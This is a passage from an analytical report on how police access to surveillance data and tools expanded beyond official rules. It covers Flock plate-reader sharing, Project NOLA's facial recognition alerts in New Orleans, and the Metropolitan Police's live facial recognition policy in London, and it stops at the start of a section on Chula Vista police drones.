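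A second setting did more damage to the city's plan by opening 29 of the 30 cameras to California agencies that the police had never approved. It stayed on until the department found it and disabled it on January 5, 2026. SB 34 may well have permitted this sharing, since both sides were California public agencies, but the setting broke the city's own stricter rule.

The city says that its own audit uncovered the problem, though a public records request from the Mountain View Voice arrived while the audit was under way. The Record, however, reports that police learned of the searches after the newspaper's request. The chief wrote about losing confidence in the vendor, and in February the city council voted to end the contract.

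The city says Flock widened access against the city's instructions. Flock says that, in general, it has never shared a customer's data without explicit permission. Both could be true only if someone in the department had agreed to the setting without realizing it, leaving a record of permission in the software. This is plausible because departments join National Lookup by ticking a single box, and police in nearby Palo Alto also said they hadn't known their cameras were part of it.

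### Border Patrol in Washington and Illinois

In Washington state, several departments had apparently set up sharing with the US Border Patrol themselves. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reviewed Flock records from 35 of the 48 agencies that were asked for them. At least eight had enabled direct sharing with Border Patrol at some point in 2025, including the Benton County sheriff's office and the police in Auburn, Lakewood and Yakima. A state law, Keep Washington Working, bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. Border Patrol also investigates crimes, and it listed reasons such as "narcotics trafficking" for some searches and "immigration" for others.

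Police officials may not know that their department's settings give an outside agency a direct connection. In Auburn and Lakewood, they said they were unaware of Border Patrol's access until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. After similar discoveries in Colorado, Flock said that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, had sent sharing requests to police departments during a pilot program and that many had accepted. If so, an employee with the right login may have accepted Border Patrol as one more partner among hundreds. The department was responsible for the setting, but it's doubtful that anyone senior checked whether it complied with state law.

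Border Patrol searched the cameras of at least ten other Washington police departments that had not explicitly authorized it to do so. Renton's sharing report listed no federal agencies, but its log recorded Border Patrol searches with the reason "usbp". The researchers could not tell whether these departments had ticked the box for National Lookup or whether Flock had let Border Patrol in some other way. Flock denies that any agency has had "backdoor" access. Either way, an administrator who checked the list of partners would have wrongly concluded that Border Patrol had no access.

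Many departments had never looked at the logs of outside searches. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to release them, arguing that the logs were not public records because their staff had not reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley said no reports existed because it had never run them.

A 2023 Illinois law restricts the sharing of plate data for immigration and abortion investigations. In August 2025, the office of Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of 12 local agencies and found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had gained access to Illinois cameras. The office blamed Flock for allowing this, in a release reprinted in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. As quoted in Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), the office also said that Flock lacked proper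 safeguards and that the company's leadership had been unaware of the CBP pilot program.

If Flock's leadership really didn't know, the access widened through a decision within the company that executives had not reviewed. An audit of 12 agencies in Illinois helped lead Flock to pause its federal pilots nationwide. Giannoulias did not say that CBP had been seeking immigration information, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Capitol Fax's *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (2025).

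Within weeks, his office found that police in Forest Park had also shared plate data with CBP, this time through software from Motorola Solutions, a competitor of Flock. The office told Motorola to work with the department to shut off the sharing.

### Searching as a favor

An agency without access can also ask someone who has it. ICE has no contract with Flock, but 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission have been looking up plates for ICE. According to Ban the Cams' summary of the report (2026), they ran 38 searches marked as immigration-related across thousands of networks in January 2026.

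Florida has formally authorized its wildlife officers to work on immigration enforcement. Hundreds of them take part in 287(g), a federal program that deputizes state and local police for this purpose. But when a town in another state shares its camera data nationwide to catch car thieves, that data may also be used for immigration enforcement, even though the town never decided to allow it.

In Washington, the same favor would usually break state law. In May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. The university researchers concluded that this almost certainly violated the Keep Washington Working Act. They also cite a report by the blog DivestSPD that federal agents had emailed police mailing lists to ask for Flock searches, and that officers in several western Washington jurisdictions had complied. In these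 cases, individual officers widened access without changing any setting or asking a superior. WSIN's analysts widened access to San Francisco's data in much the same way, although answering such requests was part of their job.

### Washington's 2026 law

Washington had no law on plate readers when the university report came out. Five months later, on March 30, 2026, the governor signed the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which took effect immediately. The law addresses most of the ways outsiders had gained access.

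Vendors must turn off sharing with unauthorized agencies by default. They may not change a system, including through updates that alter sharing permissions, without the "knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency that uses it. Because of the "or," a vendor might argue that an email announcing the change is enough. A vendor that breaks the rules is liable under the state's consumer protection act.

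Police departments may give direct access only to other state or local agencies that the law authorizes to collect plate data. They may disclose the data in other ways only when a judicial proceeding requires it. These limits rule out the direct connections to Border Patrol. It is a gross misdemeanor to search willfully and intentionally for an unauthorized purpose, or to share data in breach of the law. An officer who searches or shares data as a favor to ICE now risks prosecution, though it might be harder to convict an analyst who, like those at WSIN, did not know the rule.

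Agencies must also obtain their logs from the vendor, keep them for two years and audit them at least once a year. If California had required this in 2024, Mountain View could probably have found out what the federal agencies searched for. It would not have learned what they received, because Flock's logs recorded only searches.

The law is weakest at preventing an authorized agency from passing data on. Vendors must provide technical controls that prevent this "secondary transfer". Software can stop an unapproved agency from logging in, but it can't detect an approved analyst reading results to someone over the phone. Catching that depends on the annual audits and on analysts truthfully recording on whose behalf they are searching. Agencies must submit their first yearly reports by December 1, 2027, naming every government body that received or accessed their data.

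## New Orleans: live facial recognition alerts under a restrictive ordinance

From early 2023 to April 2025, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA compared faces on New Orleans streets with a list of wanted people and sent matches to police officers' phones, although the city had barred its police from using facial recognition for surveillance. Project NOLA had no contract with the city, and none of the known cases appeared in the reports that police were required to submit to the city council.

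### From a ban to limited use

New Orleans police were using facial recognition before any local rule mentioned it. Detectives had been asking the Louisiana State Police and the FBI for help with searches, but in November 2020 the city told the ACLU that its police department "does not employ facial recognition software". A police spokesman then said, in a statement quoted by the technology magazine Input, that "employ" meant owning the software. The superintendent at the time, Shaun Ferguson, said he hadn't known that his department had access to the technology.

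The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition on December 17, 2020. City officials could no longer "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" it, according to the text quoted in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*, an article in the local news site The Lens. The ordinance still let the city use evidence from facial recognition if it "was not generated by, with the knowledge of, or at the request of" the city. A detective could therefore act on a match that a shopkeeper sent unprompted, but could not ask for one.

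By mid-2022 New Orleans led the nation in murders, and Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police wanted to lift the ban on facial recognition. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, recounts the police testimony in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). Sergeant David Barnes told the council that during the ban police had a picture of a suspected serial rapist but identified him only much later, through DNA, after another abduction and rape. The ACLU of Louisiana objected that the police and the sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence. Both could be right, since facial recognition could help solve a serious case without changing the murder rate.

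On July 21, 2022, the council allowed police to use the software to investigate 39 violent crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). A second ordinance followed two weeks later. Its draft required a judge or magistrate to approve each request, but the criminal court judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked. The council dropped the requirement before passing the ordinance, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police supervisors still had to approve each search, and the department had to report to the council quarterly, so the council depended on the police for information about their own searches.

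### The limits and the practice

The New Orleans Police Department put the ordinance into effect through a chapter of its manual, *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022). The table compares the chapter's main limits with the findings of The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

| Subject | Police rule from October 2022 | Practice from early 2023 to April 2025 |
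|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | "NOPD shall not use facial recognition technology as a surveillance tool." | More than 200 cameras scanned passing faces for people on a watchlist. |
| Crimes covered | Requests must concern people reasonably suspected of "a crime of violence". Exceptions include missing persons. | At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. |
| Who runs the search | Trained police investigators, or examiners at the state's fusion center | Project NOLA's software, using a watchlist that its founder compiled |
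| Human review | Possible matches "undergo a peer review by other facial recognition investigators", and a supervisor gives final approval. | An app sent the name and location of a possible match straight to officers. |
| Reporting | Police record each request, the crime, the suspect's race, age and gender, and the result. | None of the cases appeared in the reports to the council. |

The rule also stated that a match alone was not probable cause for an arrest. Barnes told The Washington Post that officers are trained to establish probable cause first. They may have done so in many of these cases, but most of the detailed police reports the newspaper obtained did not mention facial recognition, so a defendant or judge could not easily check.

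### How an alert reached an officer

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. The group collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. In early 2023 Lagarde used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras that could match a face from about 700 feet away. Most of the face-matching cameras are in the French Quarter and the neighbouring business districts.

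When authorities issued a public alert for someone wanted for a felony, Lagarde and another supervisor entered them into the system, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*. If a camera found a likely match, officers with the app got an alert, looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest. Officers had signed up for the alerts individually, Lagarde said in Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. The practice could therefore spread through the force without anyone in charge approving it.

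It is unclear how many people the system was searching for. In 2023 Project NOLA wrote on Facebook that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". By December 2025 about 250 people were on its "hot lists", according to *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. The authorities wanted some of them, and Lagarde was tracking others on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. He said the lists produced hundreds of hits on a busy day, but nobody outside the group can say how many of those hits identified the right person.

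Lagarde says police could not search the system themselves or change the watchlist. But they could ask him for help. In 2024 a detective investigating a snatched phone sent him stills from a city camera. Lagarde used software that recognises clothing to find better footage of the suspect, then facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective matched the man's tattoos to photos on social media and obtained a warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the system recognised him in the French Quarter and alerted police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

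The detective corroborated the match before seeking the warrant. But the police report said only that Lagarde had helped identify the suspect, and left out the facial recognition and the live alert. Barnes maintains that the detective had asked only for videos.

In Facebook posts, Project NOLA credited its face-matching cameras with a role in at least 34 arrests. The Washington Post could not verify the number, and Barnes said Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role in a case. Lagarde said he posted only a small fraction of his matches. The true total could be higher or lower, and there is no count of people whom officers stopped and let go.

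The authorised route produced much less. A federally mandated audit in 2023 found that police had made 19 requests through the fusion center and got one match, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Investigators also complained that the process was slow. This probably explains much of the appeal of an app that gave officers a person's name and location within moments.

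### Why nothing reached the council

The reporting system relied on officers requesting searches. An officer had to fill in Form 357, a supervisor had to approve it, and the department's Professional Standards Section had to count the requests and record their results. Automatic alerts came from a camera without an officer's request, so there was no form to count. The manual also restricted requests for outside help, but only for help from "another jurisdiction, the State, or any federal agency", and Project NOLA was none of these.

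A contract might have closed the gap by requiring Project NOLA to report its matches. There was no contract, partly because New Orleans paid nothing for the service. Camera hosts, donors and governments elsewhere covered the costs. The reports the council received covered a process that detectives rarely used and omitted the Project NOLA alerts that were leading to arrests, although Lagarde was announcing some of those arrests on Facebook.

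Some officials argued that the ordinance did not apply. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a "Miss Johnson" who looks out of her window and reports a crime. Police may take tips from anyone, and a witness needs no permit to recognise a face. But Lagarde's alerts went to an app that officers had installed, and his cameras covered 200 street corners at once. In the phone case, the detective had also approached Lagarde first. Williams had helped to draft the 2020 ban when he was on the council, and its exception for outside evidence excluded anything produced with the city's knowledge.

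The department's defence resembled its explanation of "employ" five years earlier. A spokesman said that the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" the use of Project NOLA's artificial intelligence by its members. But the manual forbade officers to "use" facial recognition for surveillance, whoever owned it. The practice is best described as an informal expansion that broke the department's own rule, even if the private arrangement gave officers some reason to think it was allowed.

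The arrangement also affected people accused of crimes. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, pointed out that a private group has no duty to share information about its matches, which could be critical evidence in court. Lagarde says he answers to the people who host his cameras, because they can unplug them. People who walk past a bar with one of his cameras don't have that power.

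### The suspension

In February 2025, The Washington Post began requesting records about the alerts. A police captain then identified them as a possible problem during a review. The department stopped alerts to the district that covers the French Quarter and extended the ban to the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. On April 8, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to keep the alerts off until she was sure the app met "all the requirements of the law and policies".

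The suspension came before the newspaper published its investigation in May, but after its reporters had started asking questions. Kirkpatrick deserves credit for acting before publication, though the captain's review and the records requests were probably related. Nothing in the council's reports had prompted either the review or the requests.

The order stopped the app's alerts to city officers, but the scanning continued. Project NOLA's staff still received matches and passed on the locations of wanted people by phone, text and email. In December Lagarde was still sending the police what he called "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. Louisiana State Police and federal agencies also continued to receive matches.

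Kirkpatrick also ordered a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches had been wrong. In June Councilmember Lesli Harris asked for a full account of the department's past use of facial recognition, including records from Project NOLA. The department maintained that it had no such records.

### An attempt to legalise the alerts

Within weeks of the exposure, the council was considering an ordinance that would allow the practice. MediaJustice's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025) lists it as Ordinance 35137, dated June 12. Barnes, by then a lieutenant, wrote it, according to The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025). While drafting it, he was also working on the review of whether the alerts had broken the existing ordinance.

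The proposal would have let police use live facial recognition to find missing people and to investigate 49 actual or attempted crimes. These ranged from murder to purse snatching and possessing drugs with intent to distribute (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). The police could have signed a contract with Project NOLA or built their own network. In return, they would have had to give the council details of their software and its accuracy, and Project NOLA might have had to report its searches too.

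An undated New Orleans Police Department draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would remove the sentence forbidding use as a surveillance tool from the manual's policy statement. Instead, it lists circumstances in which officers may use the technology to locate someone, such as an arrest warrant or an investigation that a lieutenant has approved. The draft is stricter than the old rule on one point, because every arrest would require evidence independent of the match.

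The sponsors and the police cited two emergencies. On January 1, 2025, an attacker killed 14 people on Bourbon Street, and on May 16 ten inmates escaped from the local jail. Project NOLA said that state police sent it the escapees' details at 10:35 that morning and that its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes later. Police arrested one of the two. "This is the exact reason why facial recognition technology is so critical," Kirkpatrick said.

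The escape is good evidence that live matching can find a known fugitive quickly. It is weaker evidence for the ordinance, because alerts to city officers were off and the system still led to an arrest through other agencies. The Bourbon Street attack offers less support. An independent report commissioned after the attack recommended that the city explore drones, threat prediction systems and an improved crime center, but not facial recognition. A watchlist also helps only if the attacker is already on it.

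Neither emergency is a reason for police to scan crowds for purse snatchers. A narrower ordinance could have covered escaped prisoners and imminent attacks. The 2022 manual already allowed searches "to mitigate an imminent threat to health or public safety", though not live surveillance. Oliver Thomas, one of the two sponsors, told The Washington Post that mass murders and shootings were "at an all-time high". When the newspaper pointed out that the city had recorded 310 shootings in 2024, by far the fewest in 14 years of published figures, Thomas conceded that shootings were down.

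### What each side had right

The police had a better case than those emergencies suggest. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that state police and federal agents were receiving alerts from the same cameras, which Kirkpatrick called a "double standard" when she addressed a council committee. The 2022 ordinance kept the alerts from city officers but did not protect anyone from being scanned. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own network under public rules, with no use against protesters, because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". About 70 percent of residents reportedly supported police use of facial recognition in investigations, but that figure does not measure support for scanning everyone.

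Eugene Green, the other sponsor, challenged critics to name a case of abuse. They had trouble doing so because neither the police nor Project NOLA had published a log of matches and errors. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that neither had offered credible independent evidence of the system's accuracy, fairness or effectiveness. The lack of known abuses or wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

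The civil liberties objections would apply even to accurate software, which would track people more effectively. In *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council* (2025), the Institute for Justice argued that tracking people's public movements with such technology is a search under the Fourth Amendment and requires a warrant. The ACLU (2025) noted that Project NOLA could also search 30 days of stored video for one face, which would let it reconstruct where a person had been and with whom.

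Errors would matter too, especially as officers elsewhere have arrested people on uncorroborated matches. The ACLU of Louisiana argued in *Big Brother in the Big Easy* that live alerts are incompatible with the careful manual review required since 2022. This seems right for any alert meant to produce an immediate stop, since the person may be gone before a second examiner has checked the match. Keeping the review would lose much of the speed of live alerts, and the proposal leaned towards keeping the speed and relying on the officer in the street.

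The proposal banned the use of a city system for immigration enforcement, but a Louisiana law in force since August 1, 2025, made it a felony for local officials to intentionally refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. A federal court settlement still shielded the New Orleans police from most such demands, but the city was trying to end that settlement. Councilmember JP Morrell said he would vote against the proposal because an officer who obeyed the ordinance might go to jail under state law. Lagarde argued that his private network offered more protection because he would refuse such requests. The ACLU of Louisiana replied that federal agents could subpoena his data.

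Critics also objected to changing the law in response to a breach of it. In *Project Dystopia*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) argued that police who could not follow modest restrictions should lose the technology altogether. A legislature may reasonably change a rule after a breach reveals that the rule was wrong, but the council would have been deciding without the results of the department's review, which was supposed to establish what the officers had done.

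### Withdrawal, and 2026

After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the proposed ordinance in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned the new state immigration law. Unlike the Danish parliament with its DNA database, the New Orleans council left its limits in place, but it did not vote on the alerts or forbid the tips that Project NOLA was still sending. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana concluded that the city had "defaulted to a private model".

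That model depended heavily on Project NOLA's own decisions. In September, the organization cut off officers' remote access to all its cameras after homicide footage reached a television production company. Officers could still request recordings but could not watch live. Lagarde restored their access after meeting Kirkpatrick on November 4, but the face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. Lagarde said that any change to the alerts would depend on explicit city policy.

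Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reports that the network was still running in the summer of 2026. By then the police had also announced a project to send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. In August the council voted unanimously to require quarterly reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). These reports will be public, whereas facial recognition figures went to a committee chair under the 2022 ordinance. Publication would at least let residents compare the official account with what they see overhead or on Facebook.

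In September New Orleans also refused to join a $300 million federal grant program for high-tech policing, according to *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026). The refusal limits what the city can buy with federal money but has little effect on Project NOLA, because the city never paid for its cameras.

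## London: live facial recognition under a policy the courts upheld

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, openly increased its use of live facial recognition from three times in 2020 to 231 times in 2025. It publishes its rules and counts its errors, whereas New Orleans's council never received figures on the alerts in its city. In April 2026, the High Court found the London force's rules lawful. The growth was a formal expansion because the senior officers who decided on it had the authority to do so.

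### The ruling against South Wales Police

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on their common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which the courts accept as a legal basis. But scanning faces interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the state may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law". This means the rules must be public and clear enough that officers cannot act arbitrarily.

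In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police, that the Welsh force's rules did not meet this standard. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and the rules had no criteria for where the cameras could go. Both left too much to individual officers. A force could solve the problem by writing a better policy, because the court did not demand an Act of Parliament or prescribe any criteria.

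The court rejected the claimant's further argument that the interference was disproportionate. The cameras may have scanned him, but nobody had stopped him. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and held that it did not carry more weight because many other people were in the same position. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court's judgment on the London policy, summarises this reasoning as "judgment not multiplication".

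### From watchlist to stop

The Met's current policy took effect on 11 September 2024. An officer who wants to use the cameras fills in a form. For a high-crime area, the form must name the main types of offence there. An authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above, must be satisfied that the operation is proportionate and that no less intrusive method would work. The police compile a watchlist, and the software turns each photograph on it into a set of numbers describing the face.

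On the street, the software does the same for everyone who walks through the camera's zone and scores how closely each face resembles those on the list. A score above a threshold, 0.64 since July 2024, triggers an alert. If there is no alert, the system deletes the numbers immediately and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

Trained officers then compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Under the policy, they should generally do so, but not automatically, and an alert alone should not be sufficient grounds for an arrest or search. On paper, then, an alert alone leads to a conversation at most, although the person may not feel free to walk away.

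### More precise and also broader

The table compares the terms the Met announced for its launch, as reported by Thompson (2020) in *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*, with the 2024 policy as the judges describe it.

| Subject | Announced in January 2020 | Policy from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Wanted individuals, predominantly suspects in serious violence, gun and knife crime, and child sexual exploitation | At crime hotspots: suspects in the types of crime common there, suspects in any serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders or public protection supervision |
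| Watchlist size | Up to 2,500 | 13,419 to 19,199 in practice, up to May 2025 |
| Places | Where serious offenders are most likely to be | Hotspots and nearby access routes; critical infrastructure; public events facing a likely threat; places where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be |

The 2020 terms were an announcement, and the word "predominantly" left room for other suspects. Still, few readers would have expected the police to use the cameras to find shoplifters. By the end of 2024 the Metropolitan Police was publicising arrests for offences "ranging from shoplifting to rape". The new policy's list of hotspot offences includes theft, fraud, property damage and immigration offences. The policy addresses both criticisms in Bridges by defining who may be on a watchlist and where the cameras may go, but the clear limits that Bridges required can still be wide.

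To define crime hotspots, for example, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each for the number, seriousness and frequency of its crimes. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Because hexagons are ranked against each other, some will always qualify. If crime halved evenly across London, the Met could still use the cameras in about as many places as before.

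The policy does exclude some uses. At public events, the Met may use the cameras only if it has intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. It used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 but not at the Unite the Kingdom rally that September. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Met said it had no intelligence that people at the rally would threaten public safety. The rule therefore affected where the Met used the cameras, although the Met assessed the threat itself.

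### From vans to lamp posts

Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, counts three deployments in 2020, none in 2021, six in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025 in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. The number rose most in 2024, and the old policy still applied for more than eight months of that year. Watchlists also exceeded the announced 2,500 names under the old policy, reaching at least 10,000 in 2023.

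The Met's first annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025. The force made 962 arrests using the technology in that time, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts, or about ten alerts and five arrests per deployment. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The number of different people scanned is unknown, because the system deletes unmatched faces and would count a daily commuter again on each trip.

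The rate of false alerts fell as use grew. From January to early September 2024, the system gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in all of 2025, or fewer than one in 250,000. The Met raised the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, which probably explains much of the improvement.

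Arrests rose from 540 in 2024 to 1,130 in 2025 (the second figure is Garbett's count). Officers also stopped 925 people in 2025 without taking further action. There were only 12 false alerts, so the cameras must have identified nearly all of these people correctly. Officers were presumably checking that many of them were complying with court orders. Garbett points out that the courts made many such orders before the cameras were common, and may not have foreseen that an order could lead to stops like these.

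Until October 2025 all the cameras were on vans. The Met then began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of a pedestrianised street. Staff could watch the feeds remotely, but the cameras ran only when officers were nearby, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in six months, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

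In June 2026 the Met announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep up with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Permanent cameras on Oxford Street were to follow in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

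The new cameras may scan many more people for each arrest than those in Croydon. In Westminster, the borough that includes the West End, vans scanned more than a million faces in 2025 for 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is about one arrest for every 6,800 faces, compared with one for every 2,700 in Croydon. The watchlists and crowds probably differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what will happen on Oxford Street.

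The Met had promised to publish a revised policy by March 2026. In November its website still listed that date, and the Met said there that the existing documents remained in force. Unless the Met publishes the revision before the Oxford Street cameras start, they will operate under a policy it wrote when all its cameras were on vans. In November 100 officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposes the technology. The handheld tool has a separate policy, and the Met says it will evaluate the trial before considering wider use.

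### The stop near London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 the cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court wanted the brother for breaching bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking the brother's record and seeing a passport photo on Thompson's phone.

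Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met in May 2024. Carlo had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because the Met had announced it would use the cameras there. The Met was already reviewing its policy and admitted that parts of it could seem more permissive than intended. After publishing the new version in September, it settled the original claim and agreed to pay Thompson. The lawsuit may have helped to make the rules clearer, but the Met had decided on the review two months before the claim.

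Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy. They accepted that the Met may use live facial recognition and write its own rules for it, but argued that the policy failed the requirement of foreseeability, which means that a power must not depend in practice on "the will of those who apply it". They said the policy let the police choose virtually any crowded place in London and wait for someone on the watchlist to walk by.

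They made three main points:

- The police may identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which the claimants called opaque and subjective.
- A burglar from south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east, so the list did not really limit the location.
- The section on proportionality only told officers to obey the law.

Holgate and Farbey rejected all three on 21 April 2026. They read "operational experience" as the force's collective knowledge, which must still indicate that an area belongs in the top quarter for crime. They contrasted this with an earlier stop and search power that the European Court of Human Rights had condemned because it let an officer act on a hunch. They held that the rules on purpose, people and places work together, and that the guidance on proportionality is specific enough to restrain officers, for example by instructing them to treat clinics,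 schools and places of worship as sensitive.

The claimants' expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that the rules on hotspots and access routes covered 85% of the Met's area, or 62% counting only roads and paths. The Met's figure, which counted only places within a hotspot where a camera could physically operate, was 7.6%. The judges refused to admit the professor's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful. They also noted that the reports did not address how crowded the places were, although the claimants' argument was about crowds.

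The judges' reasoning about the length of watchlists is weaker. The Met conceded that a list may include people with no link to the place, including anyone wanted by the courts. The judges replied that extra names cause "no more or less intrusion" for innocent passers-by. But they also cited tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, in which a longer list produced more errors, since each added name is another person a passer-by might resemble. At the old threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched one face in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. The risk of a false match is small at today's threshold, but Thompson was wrongly matched.

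### What the judges did not decide

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not ask whether the Met's use of the cameras was proportionate, overall or in any one deployment. Nor did they challenge the decision to define hotspots by the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, or the possibility that facial recognition would be linked to ordinary CCTV, because that would be speculation about the future. The ruling is therefore good authority for the vans but much weaker for Oxford Street.

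The judges also did not decide whether the Met follows its own policy. In 2023 London officials said that the police drew up each watchlist to suit the operation and its location. Garbett found that nearly every list was longer than the one before, as if the police kept adding names to a single base list. Holgate and Farbey agreed that lists of identical length suggested that the police had reused them in different places, but could not rule on this because the claimants had not made it part of their case. In the new policy's first eight months, the average list had 15,537 names, more than the roughly 13,100 faces that the cameras scanned in an average deployment.

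Discrimination also received little attention. The judges called the submissions on it "thin", and nobody contradicted the Met's evidence that laboratory tests had found no significant difference by race. But in the annual report, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the racial makeup of the passers-by and the watchlists. If half of the passers-by were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and much less often if the share was lower.

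### Who decides how much is enough

Under the policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. But authorising officers judge one operation at a time, and the judges' account of the policy includes no requirement to refuse the 231st deployment of the year because of the previous 230. The courts have so far reasoned similarly. If the effect on each passer-by is negligible and does not grow with the number of people scanned, three million scans are no harder to justify than three thousand.

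An internal board oversees the programme as a whole, but it answers to the Met's management. Elected councils have not been able to block deployments. Newham's council voted in January 2023 to ask for an end to them, but Garbett counts 31 in the borough since then. Islington's council passed a similar motion in 2024.

In practice, the supply of officers and equipment is probably the main limit on the number of deployments. A central group decides which operations get the cameras, and cameras on lamp posts remove the need for a van. Outsiders cannot tell how many more deployments the Met could run, because it does not collate their cost and has refused to say how many officers they take.

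Parliament could limit how many faces the police scan each year. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a legal framework for facial recognition, and in January 2026 it promised a dedicated framework and 40 more camera vans for England and Wales. In June, Big Brother Watch was still asking the Met to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament had legislated. A new law could copy the 2024 policy's careful rules on people and places and still leave the police to decide how many millions of faces to scan.

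## Chula Vista: police drones sent to emergency calls

Chula Vista, a city in San Diego County, California, was the first in the United States to send police drones to 911 calls. The police started in October 2018, flying drones from the roof of their headquarters to places within about a mile. By May 2026 they had flown more than 25,000 missions and could cover nearly the whole city. Their range grew because federal officials waived an aviation rule that had kept the drones close to their pilots. The police promised from the start that the drones would respond to calls and not patrol, and they still say so.

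### From a 911 call to a flight

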